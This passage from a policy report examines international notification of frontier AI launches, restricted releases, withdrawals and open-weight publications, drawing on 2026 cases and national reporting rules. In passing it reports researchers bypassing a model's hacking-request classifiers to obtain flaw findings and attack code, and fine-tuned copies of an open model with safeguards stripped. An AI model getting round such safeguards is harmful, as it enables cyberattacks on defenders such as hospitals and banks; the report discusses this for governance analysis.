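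Rivalry probably matters more. The other side's companies would learn from a deployment notice when to expect a competing product, and might have time to prepare to distil it. This objection is weak for a public launch if the notice comes only a day or two ahead, because nobody can train on the model's answers until it is available. It is much stronger for internal use, where a notice could reveal a model its developer has kept secret. China has its own reasons for caution. Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up, and a rule on open-weight releases would affect Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

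Both governments can also benefit from reporting incidents without trusting each other much. Sun argues that a notification mechanism requires them only to accept that they share certain vulnerabilities. If an AI agent malfunctions and damages foreign computers, the victim may believe it was deliberately attacked, and both governments would want to correct that mistake quickly. A deployment notice benefits the two sides less evenly, since the recipient gains time to prepare while the sender gives up some secrecy.

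Incident notices, though, will probably be no easier to obtain than launch notices. A government that reports an incident may have to admit that one of its own companies caused harm, perhaps to the country it is notifying. Health officials have hesitated to report outbreaks for similar reasons. A company launching a product, by contrast, usually wants people to know about it. A commitment to report incidents therefore seems easier to defend domestically than to keep in an emergency.

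### How much should the two countries promise?

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical best practices, with no negotiated commitments. In their Brookings commentary, they propose limiting it to shared technical risks such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI systems. They would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models, where the two governments' interests conflict. Officials could mention a coming launch, but neither government would have to notify the other. Excluding open-source policy would also make it hard to discuss releases of model weights.

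The R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues that the two countries should talk but sign no agreement, because breaking one would be easy and hard to detect. This is a strong argument against a rule on internal deployments, since a company that kept a deployment secret would also hide its government's failure to report it, but a much weaker one against a rule on public launches, where a missing notice would be obvious. R Street's position would also allow each government to give notice voluntarily, as China did before its 2024 missile test over the Pacific.

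Two other analysts would ask for more. Paul Triolo favours crisis management with red lines, meaning acts or abilities that both sides treat as unacceptable. Deployment notices could fit this approach if a red line concerns what a model can do, since each government would want to hear about a model that came close to the line before anyone used it. Chris McGuire wants agreements that constrain the parties. A notice alone would not satisfy him, but it could form part of a larger agreement, as missile launch notices did in the draft START treaty.

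Scholars at Tsinghua prefer to start with narrow problems that worry both countries, including major incidents. The university's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising area for early cooperation and suggests confidence-building measures to reduce cyber incidents that involve AI. It does not list deployment notices among these measures, but a warning before the release of a model with unusual hacking ability would serve the same purpose. This approach is probably the most open to a first, limited rule, because the rule would cover only models that pose a danger both governments already recognise. It would give them little reason to report a model whose main effect was to speed up a rival's research.

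Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that both countries could easily set up a notification mechanism but may not use it effectively. He also sees the lack of private-sector involvement as a gap in the plan. This gap would matter even more for deployments than for incidents, because a government can hear about an attack from its victims but will usually learn of a planned release only if the developer tells it.

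## Claude Mythos and Claude Fable: a restricted release, a public launch and a sudden withdrawal

Governments learned at very different times about two major Anthropic releases and a withdrawal between April and June 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced that selected organisations were using Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills. On 9 June it launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with added safeguards. It withdrew Fable 5 worldwide three days later, after an order from the US government. American officials knew about each event beforehand, while the European Commission spent most of this period asking for access.

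### Mythos Preview in April

Anthropic announced the model together with Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic had already used the model to find thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

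Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, and Anthropic had been discussing its abilities with US officials. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, met the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about the model, according to Heise's *Anthropic AI Mythos*.

German officials knew less. Claudia Plattner, who heads the federal cybersecurity office (BSI), said her agency had learned how the model worked by talking to its developers at Anthropic but had not been able to test it. The Star's *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* (2026) reported that by 16 April German banks were examining the risks with the authorities, and supervisors at the European Central Bank were preparing to question bankers.

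Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model, although it is unclear whether testing began before 7 April. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

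No Chinese institution took part in Glasswing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, according to Brookings.

### The European Commission's requests

Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that by 11 May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and still had no access. Washington was also an obstacle. According to reports summarised by Quartz, it had blocked at least some of Anthropic's attempts to widen the programme, and the company regarded American clearance as a condition for giving the model to foreign governments. The US government was therefore influencing other states' access to the model well before it issued any export order.

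The Commission had little legal leverage. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* explains that its power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models would begin only on 2 August. The Act's obligations also start when a developer places a model on the European market, so a release to a few chosen partners may not trigger them. CEPA's *Europe should blame itself for its Mythos exclusion* argues that European regulation gave Anthropic a rational reason to exclude Europe from the Mythos release.

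Commission officials went to San Francisco at the end of May. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, join Glasswing.

### Fable 5 and the order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Anyone could use Fable 5, but smaller AI systems called classifiers screened for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model, and redirected them to a weaker model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had its hacking safeguards lifted, only to Glasswing partners. The US government and the British institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

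Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, this was the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model.

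Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers' prompts had led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that much weaker models could do the same. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* notes that what prompted the order is still in dispute.

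Allied governments had no warning. When the British government asked for an exemption, the White House told it there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). On 26 June US officials let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. They lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In mid-July Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American users.

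### Did ENISA have access before the cut-off?

News reports disagree on whether ENISA had access before the order. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the order had cut ENISA off. On 25 June, The Next Web listed the agency among organisations that had lost access, but also described it as having only been in talks.

Official statements suggest that ENISA had been offered access but did not yet have it. In early June an ENISA official said the agency had no active access because the EU still had to arrange secure handling of the model (Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*). On 1 July the Commission said the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", as quoted in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA was testing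 Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA therefore very probably lost the prospect of access in June, not a working account. Constantin also reports that some early testers, including Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview after the order, so any account ENISA had for that version might have survived.

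The table shows what each government is known to have had before each event.

| Government | Before the announcement of 7 April | Before the launch of 9 June | Before the withdrawal of 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Discussions with Anthropic about the model | Tests of Fable's safeguards | Full knowledge, as it issued the order |
| United Kingdom | Unclear | Tests of Fable's safeguards | No known warning |
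| Germany | Unclear when contact began | Public information and a talk with developers | No known warning |
| European Union | No known warning | Several meetings and an offer of access to Mythos | No known warning |
| China | No known warning | Public information | No known warning |

### Is notice of a public launch pointless?

Notifying other governments of a launch can give them advance warning and technical information, and governments had very unequal amounts of both. Some may object that notices are unnecessary because everybody hears about launches anyway. That applies to a notice that reports only the launch itself, such as a diplomatic message on 9 June that Anthropic had released Fable 5, which would have told other governments nothing they could not read in the news.

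A notice sent 30 days before the launch of Fable 5 would have arrived on 10 May. By then, other governments knew that such models existed, and Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted to make them widely available. But the governments did not know whether that would take a month or a year. With a date, a bank supervisor could have decided whether to ask for checks urgently in May or include them in the next annual review.

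A notice on 10 May would have given a provisional launch date and described safeguards that Anthropic was still building. The company doubled the number of staff working on Fable's hacking safeguards in the month before the launch. An AI notice would probably need a launch window of several weeks, rather than the four days in the 1988 missile agreement, and a short update if the safeguards changed.

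Technical information would help defenders decide what to protect first. The British results suggested that small, weakly defended company networks were in the most immediate danger. They were less informative about industrial equipment, because in a second simulation the model got stuck on ordinary computer systems before reaching the industrial ones. The institute published these findings, but a government that received them before a launch could act sooner. Plattner's conversation with the developers shows that a developer can share some technical information without giving access to the model.

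The Commission's dispute with Anthropic was mainly about access to Mythos, which a notification rule would not have provided. By May the Commission already knew that the model existed and roughly what it could do, but it wanted to run its own tests.

#### What defenders could do with 30 days

Organisations without access to a new model can still make themselves harder to attack. The AI Security Institute recommends installing security updates regularly, controlling who can log in, configuring systems securely and keeping full logs. A hospital could use a month to work through its backlog of updates and replace old passwords. A bank could arrange for engineers to be on call when software makers start releasing large numbers of fixes. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, told firms in April to be ready to fix newly discovered flaws quickly.

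They could also look for flaws with the models they already have. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told a European Parliament committee in May that companies were successfully using less sophisticated models to repair their own software. Anthropic's tests after the June order partly support this, because every model it tried could reproduce the attack demonstration in the Amazon report. But Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable had added little danger.

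Finding and repairing unknown flaws takes longer, even with the new model. Anthropic found thousands in a few weeks, and some developers, including the makers of OpenBSD, had issued repairs before the April announcement. But many flaws were still unrepaired on 7 April. For these, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that can later prove what it knew without revealing the flaw. The company promised a public report within 90 days and said that defending the world's software might take years. Judging by this record, 30 days is enough time to prepare for many repairs but far too little to complete them.

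Warning is most useful before attackers can use the model. Few outsiders could use Mythos Preview in April, so an earlier notice would have protected hospitals and banks less than its length suggests. Fable 5 reached the public 63 days after the first announcement. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described the restriction at the outset as a way to give the software industry time to prepare. If a developer released a model with similar abilities straight to the public, nobody would have that time, and a 30-day notice would be much more useful than it would have been for Fable.

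### Should a restricted release be notifiable?

A rule that covered only public launches would have missed the release of Mythos Preview. It would have required notice of Fable 5 two months later, when governments already knew about this class of model. This gap could matter more in future, because developers may restrict more releases. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in June US officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

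A restricted release is also easier for a rival to misread. In April, a Chinese official could have seen Project Glasswing as an American company giving a powerful hacking tool to other American companies while consulting the US government. Anthropic said the purpose was defensive, and the repaired flaws support this, but the same model could find ways into Chinese networks. A notice could at least have listed the kinds of organisation involved and given a contact for questions.

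The drafters would have to decide whether the announcement or the first real use triggers notification. Some Glasswing partners had been using the model for weeks before 7 April, so a notice on the day of the announcement would already have been late. But if every outside test counted, developers would have to report routine trials with a handful of customers. A workable trigger might be the first time an outside organisation uses a frontier model for its own work, if testers have found that the model's hacking ability clearly exceeds that of any public model. Use by government evaluators and safety testers would not count.

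A threshold based on the number of users would be easier to check but less reliable. Glasswing began with about 50 organisations and had grown to 150 in 15 countries by July, according to Brookings. A threshold of 100 organisations would have exempted the April release, although the model was already finding flaws in every major operating system. The developer could also have stayed below the limit by choosing a few very large partners.

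### Should a withdrawal be notifiable?

A government that orders a withdrawal knows about it before the developer does, so it does not depend on the developer for the information, as it does with a launch. The US government could have told its allies about the June order when it told Anthropic, but British and European officials learned of it when their access ended or from the news.

The surprise did political damage. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, and the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said others can unplug the infrastructure they control. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports both reactions, as well as calls for Europe to build its own models. A warning might have reduced suspicion that Washington was targeting allies, especially if it had included an explanation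 of the reported security problem and a date for reviewing the order, though Europe would still have depended on American technology.

Advance notice could defeat the purpose of an emergency withdrawal, because anyone misusing the model would know how long they had left. An AI rule could instead require notice when access ends, much as the Vienna Document requires it when a snap exercise begins. The notice would state which versions the developer had withdrawn, who could still use them and how long the measure might last. A government might be unwilling to share even this much, since the letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the security concern.

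Such a notice would be most useful to allies that rely on a model. A rival that never had access would care more about who can still use it. After 26 June, American organisations had access to Mythos 5 again but foreign partners did not. To other states, this could have looked as if the United States were turning a commercial product into a national asset, so notice of a partial restoration would also be useful.

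### The case against early notice

Rivals learn from early notice what exists and what to steal. Suppose the US government had notified China on 8 March, 30 days before the Mythos announcement. Chinese intelligence would have learned that an American company had a model of unmatched hacking ability. A thief could have tried to take the model's weights, but Anthropic's growing list of unrepaired software flaws might have been an even better target, because the thief could have used it immediately, without the computers needed to run the model.

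This risk can rise when more people know about a model or when more people can use it. According to VKTR, an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's most dangerous model within days of its launch. The incident supports caution about adding testers, though it does not show that publicity caused the breach. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that Anthropic may have limited access partly to reduce the risk of leaks. A notice would not add users, but more officials would learn about the model before the public did.

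The objection is much weaker for Fable 5. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, so a notice on 10 May would have given rivals little more than the launch date and an outline of the safeguards. They could have used the date to time their own launches or prepare for distillation, but distillation could not have begun before the launch.

The risk of theft is therefore a reason to vary the lead time. A government could notify a rival state of a restricted release on the day outside organisations start work, which would correct some misunderstandings without exposing the model weeks earlier. Giving 30 days' notice of a public launch would add little risk if the developer has already announced the model's abilities. The hardest case is a secret model that its developer plans to launch directly to the public, because early warning would help both defenders and thieves the most. A notice about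 such a model could give the launch window and the type of software most at risk, but withhold the developer's name until the release.

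## Rules that make developers tell their own government first

A government can notify other states only of the AI launches it knows about, so its notifications depend heavily on what developers have to tell it. Laws in the European Union, California, New York and China require developers to report on new models or services, while the US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements.

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Timing |
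|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notice | A model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in training, or the developer learns that it will | European Commission | Within two weeks |
| EU Code of Practice, Model Report | The developer places the model on the EU market | The Commission's AI Office | By market placement |
| California, SB 53 | A developer deploys a new frontier model, above 10²⁶ FLOP | The public, through the developer's website | Before or at deployment |
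| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California |
| China, 2023 measures | A public AI service could influence opinion or mobilise people | Cyberspace Administration of China | In practice, before public launch |
| US testing agreements | The developer has signed an agreement | The Commerce Department's AI testing office | Before public release, with no published minimum |
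| US order of June 2026 (voluntary) | A model has advanced hacking ability | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once a model has "high impact capabilities" or the developer knows that it will (Pistillo and Stix, 2024, *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*). The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers reserve computers for large training runs in advance, so they can often tell before training ends that a model will pass this threshold. The Commission may therefore learn of a model months before its launch, but the notice covers the model's size and abilities and need not give a launch date.

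The Model Report comes later and contains more, describing the model, the risks the developer found and the safeguards. It is part of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined and must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

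The Code also recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. A developer that follows this advice has a testable model, and presumably a rough launch date, about four weeks before release. A 30-day notice to other governments would therefore require little information that the developer did not already have.

The AI Act makes American companies that want to sell in Europe report directly to the Commission, a foreign authority, without going through Washington. The Commission has much less leverage if a developer keeps a model off the European market, as its long wait for access to Claude Mythos showed.

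The number of reports depends heavily on the threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, cites estimates from May 2026 that put about fifteen models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP and only three above 10²⁶. Those three came from xAI and OpenAI, and none from Anthropic, although its Mythos model had just alarmed governments on two continents. The list may be incomplete, since outsiders have to estimate training compute when a developer doesn't publish it. A foreign government would have the same problem when checking whether a model should have been notified. The EU can also designate a smaller model as a serious risk, whereas California's legislators considered a weaker version of that power and dropped it.

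### California and New York

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report gives the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. These companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation if they fail to publish. The statute defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so the requirement can cover restricted releases as well as public ones.

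Developers used to be free to publish such information after launch. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but didn't publish its system card until August, as Pistillo and Stix point out. SB 53 prohibits such a delay for the models it covers, but a report published at launch still gives nobody time to prepare. The law also gives the US government no head start, because Chinese officials can read the report on the company's website at the same time as American officials. California's emergency services office receives some confidential material, including summaries of risks from internal use, but it does not conduct diplomacy for the United States.

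New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, apart from faster incident reports and more detailed safety plans. (CSIS gives January 2027 as the starting date for SB 53 too, but the California law was already in force in January 2026.)

### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, issued in 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service has "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization", the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*). The rules formally allow providers to file within ten working days after a service starts, but in practice the Cyberspace Administration expects large public chatbots to pass its review before they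 launch.

Carvao stresses that the Chinese system is closely tied to control of information. As a result, a developer must register an ordinary chatbot with many users, but not a model with exceptional hacking skills that it uses only internally. The regulator publishes lists of registered services, from which foreign officials can learn some names but little about what the models can do. Chinese diplomats who wanted to warn another country about a dangerous model could not rely on these filings alone.

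### The United States

In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to submit their safety-test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and US federal arrangements since then have been voluntary.

#### Testing agreements

On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of still-unreleased advanced models. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so testers can see what the underlying model can do. CAISI can therefore know a good deal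 about a model before any foreign government has heard of it. But the announcement does not specify which models a developer must provide, or how long before release.

#### The June order

President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

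The 30 days are a maximum, so two days of access would also fit the wording. The period ends at the release to partners, not at the public launch. Officials could therefore know about a model released in stages, as the Mythos class was, months before the public could use it.

The lobbying firm BGR reports in its analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. Companies might also oppose a long lead time for notices to other states if they expected officials to use that time for a review.

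Officials finished the framework around the end of July. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that it applies only to closed models with leading hacking abilities and exempts American open-weight models. Executives thought skipping the voluntary review was risky, and OpenAI delayed its newest models while officials completed the framework. The large closed-model developers will therefore probably take part, especially after the export-control order against Anthropic in June.

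#### GPT-5.6 and the September accord

OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the Trump administration's request. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that by mid-July, officials were deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves private releases. Whether or not this role amounts to approval, officials who help choose the users must know about a restricted release before it happens, so the US government has enough information to notify another state.

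The White House accord of 29 September adds much less. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. Deutscher (2026) lists its four parts in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*: internal controls, a dedicated safety team, an external auditor and an independent board committee. In December the companies agreed to form the teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for the controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees should aim to meet by then.

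These pledges are voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors' reports go to the board committees. None of the four parts requires a company to tell the government about a launch, though an auditor could later check whether a company's notices were accurate.

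### From the developer to a foreign government

Suppose an American developer finishes a model with strong hacking skills on 1 February and plans to give it to selected companies on 15 March. The developer asks whether the model is covered, the NSA director decides that it is, and officials get access on 13 February. The State Department can't notify Japan or China until someone gives it the planned release date and a description of the model.

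The information may never reach the NSA. Participation is voluntary, and the developer may regard its launch date as a trade secret or believe that the model falls outside the framework. Ramkumar's sources expected that companies and the White House could read the definition of leading hacking ability differently, and that Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part. State law would not fill the gap. SB 53 requires no transparency report until outside users first get access to the model, and large developers send their regular summaries of risks from internal use to California's emergency services office, not to Washington.

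Other rules restrict what officials can do with the information once they have it. The June order subjects the government's access to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. The test that determines which models are covered is classified, so officials could not share its results with a foreign government without authorisation, which they would be very unlikely to get for China. But the launch date and intended users come from the developer, so the government could share these with the developer's consent. Companies could give that consent in advance when they join the framework.

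It is hard to tell whether the framework allows this, because the White House has not published it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued for the text. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government replied on 30 October and withheld all 60 pages that officials had found, including the seven-page framework. For the framework, the government cited exemptions covering classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and privileged internal documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal.

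Foreign governments therefore don't know which models the framework covers. If Washington promised to notify them of every covered model and then sent nothing for six months, they couldn't tell whether there had been no such model or whether officials had set the threshold too high. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban could end early testing like the work Britain's AI Security Institute did for Fable 5. Washington might still be able to notify other governments about a model without giving them access to it.

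Europe and China also have confidentiality rules. Article 78 of the AI Act protects trade secrets in what companies submit, but lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. Allies could probably reach such an agreement more easily than rivals. China's 2023 measures require the people who carry out assessments to keep state and commercial secrets confidential. A notice limited to facts the developer is about to publish would avoid most of these confidentiality problems in Europe, China and the United States.

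### What to publish and what to tell only governments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to be open about how they manage risks. Where publishing more detailed information would be harmful, they promised to share it with "trusted actors", including their home governments. The companies did not specify what they would share or when, and researchers have since tried to do so.

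Pistillo and Stix want developers to report early signs of a dangerous ability to national AI safety institutes as soon as internal tests reveal them. One such sign might be that a model can find flaws in a single program but cannot yet break into a whole network. The institutes would protect the reports more strictly as the ability came closer to an agreed red line, classifying them if necessary. They could then exchange reports with foreign counterparts that guaranteed enough security. Officials would get information earlier than they would from a report at launch. But the most worrying reports would be the hardest to send abroad, and a rival state's institute would be unlikely to qualify to receive them.

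Belfield would have developers start reporting even earlier, before training, and would decide separately for each type of information who receives it. For example, a company could state publicly that its cybersecurity meets its commitments, but tell only its home government which security level it has reached and how. Belfield expects this to add little work because companies already have the information. Release dates are more difficult because competition authorities sometimes treat them as commercially sensitive. Rivals that exchanged dates privately could face antitrust problems, but Belfield thinks they would avoid these by giving the dates to a government or to the public.

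Belfield leaves open whether companies should publish expected dates and computing power. A launch notice to another state has to include a date, but a window of two or three weeks would reveal less to competitors than an exact day. The exact computing power is easier to leave out, because the recipient only needs to know that the model is above a threshold.

### A minimal launch notice

A government could write a short notice almost entirely from information that existing rules require developers to provide. The entries below are for an invented model.

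| Field | Example entry | Existing source |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and model | Company X, Model A | EU notice, SB 53 report |
| Launch window | 1 to 21 March 2027 | SB 53 report, which gives the release date |
| Type of release | Public launch; the developer keeps the weights | Partly the SB 53 report |
| Intended uses | Programming and office work | SB 53 report |
| Size | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | EU notice |
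| Main risk | Unusually good at finding software flaws | EU Model Report, SB 53 risk summary |
| Safeguards and testing | Filters for hacking requests; outside evaluators took part | EU Model Report, partly the SB 53 report |
| Contact | A named office in the home government | None |

The notice leaves out test scores, unpatched software flaws, the location of computers and the names of early customers. Thieves and attackers could use these details, and the recipient can prepare without them. For a restricted release, the sender would describe the kinds of organisation involved, such as banks or software makers.

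The main difficulty is that developers have to provide most of this information only at launch, so the rules would need to require the same few fields about 30 days earlier. In the United States, the voluntary framework could ask for these fields and for the developer's consent to share them abroad. US officials could not quote the NSA's test, so they would also need a separate, unclassified description of the main risk. China would have to add a question about hacking ability to its filings, because the 2023 measures require filings based on influence on public opinion.

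The recipient could check part of the notice even though the sender wrote it. Belfield points out that training dates, computing power, data and expected ability should be roughly consistent, so a mismatch is a reason to ask questions. The short notice has too few of these figures for a full comparison, but its size and risk entries allow a rough one. After an American launch, foreign officials could also compare the notice with the developer's SB 53 report. If the notice described an office assistant and the report described a tool for finding software flaws, they could ask the contact office to explain the difference.

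## Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo: releases of model weights that cannot be recalled

Moonshot AI, a developer in Beijing, published the weights of its large model Kimi K3.1 Pro on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November 2026, and Amazon did the same with its large model Ergo on 1 December. When the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company could switch the model off for everyone. Moonshot and Amazon can't do that, because other people hold complete copies of their models.

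### What the two companies published

Moonshot AI first released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October as a hosted model, available through its apps and its service for programmers. The launch post, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, promised the full weights by 4 November, which gave readers 12 days' notice. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face. Moonshot had taken much the same approach with the previous version, Kimi K3. It unveiled K3 on 17 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

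Amazon announced Ergo and released its weights on the same day, during its annual cloud-computing conference. In *Introducing Amazon Ergo*, Amazon (2026) presents it as a model that customers can run on their own hardware for programming and long office tasks. Its weights consist of 1.1 trillion numbers, called parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo is also weaker overall, scoring 38 points to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 47 on an independent index cited in KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German guide to the release.

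Ergo's licence lets anyone run, modify, retrain and redistribute the model without a fee, as The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) explains. A company that offers Ergo to others as a hosted service needs a separate contract if its group revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months. Kimi K3's licence has a clause with the same threshold (Willison, 2026), and Moonshot wrote another licence for K3.1 Pro. Amazon also forbids users from deliberately bypassing Ergo's safeguards. These terms give the two companies grounds to sue a large cloud provider, but they would do little to restrain a criminal or an intelligence service.

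Moonshot said more than Amazon about dangerous abilities. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. In Moonshot's own tests of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released version 81 percent, and the earlier Kimi K3 33.3 percent. The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the gain over Kimi K3. Maier (2026) noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check these figures until the weights appeared.

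Amazon's announcement is mostly about speed, cost and coding scores. Under its safety framework, Amazon applies extra safeguards if tests show that a frontier model has crossed a "Critical Capability Threshold", for example in helping people build weapons. In January, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) published such an evaluation of an earlier Amazon model, Nova 2.0 Lite, covering chemical, biological and nuclear risks and offensive hacking. No comparable public report on Ergo is known.

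No government is known to have received advance notice of either set of weights beyond Moonshot's public announcement. Chinese regulators may have known about the hosted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro from their review of large public chatbots, but that review covers hosted services, not downloadable weights. American officials were even less likely to have heard about Ergo in advance, because the voluntary framework of June exempts American open-weight models and Amazon did not sign the September accord.

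### Why nobody can recall the weights

A model's weights are ordinary computer files, and everyone who downloads them gets the whole model. If Amazon deleted Ergo from Hugging Face, people who had downloaded it would still have their copies, and any of them could upload it elsewhere.

Other companies soon offer the model too. On 27 July, the day by which Moonshot had promised to release Kimi K3's weights, Willison noted that seven providers were already selling access to it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Moonshot could not have shut down those companies' services, so a government that wanted to stop people using K3 would have had to approach each provider, possibly in several countries.

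Users can also run the model on their own machines without contacting the developer. Anthropic can see suspicious requests to a hosted model and block the account, but Moonshot can't see what a company does with Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own data centre. For now, the size of these models limits who can run them. According to KIberblick, the smallest official version of Ergo takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight of the newest data-centre chips, depending on the type. A gaming computer can't run it, but a university, a mid-sized company or a well-funded criminal group can rent suitable machines.

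Finally, users can change the model. Fine-tuning it, or training it further, on examples of a model answering dangerous questions can make it less likely to refuse them. Versions of Ergo with the safeguards removed were circulating on Hugging Face by 2 December, one day after the release. They break Amazon's licence, as KIberblick notes, but people can copy them as easily as the original.

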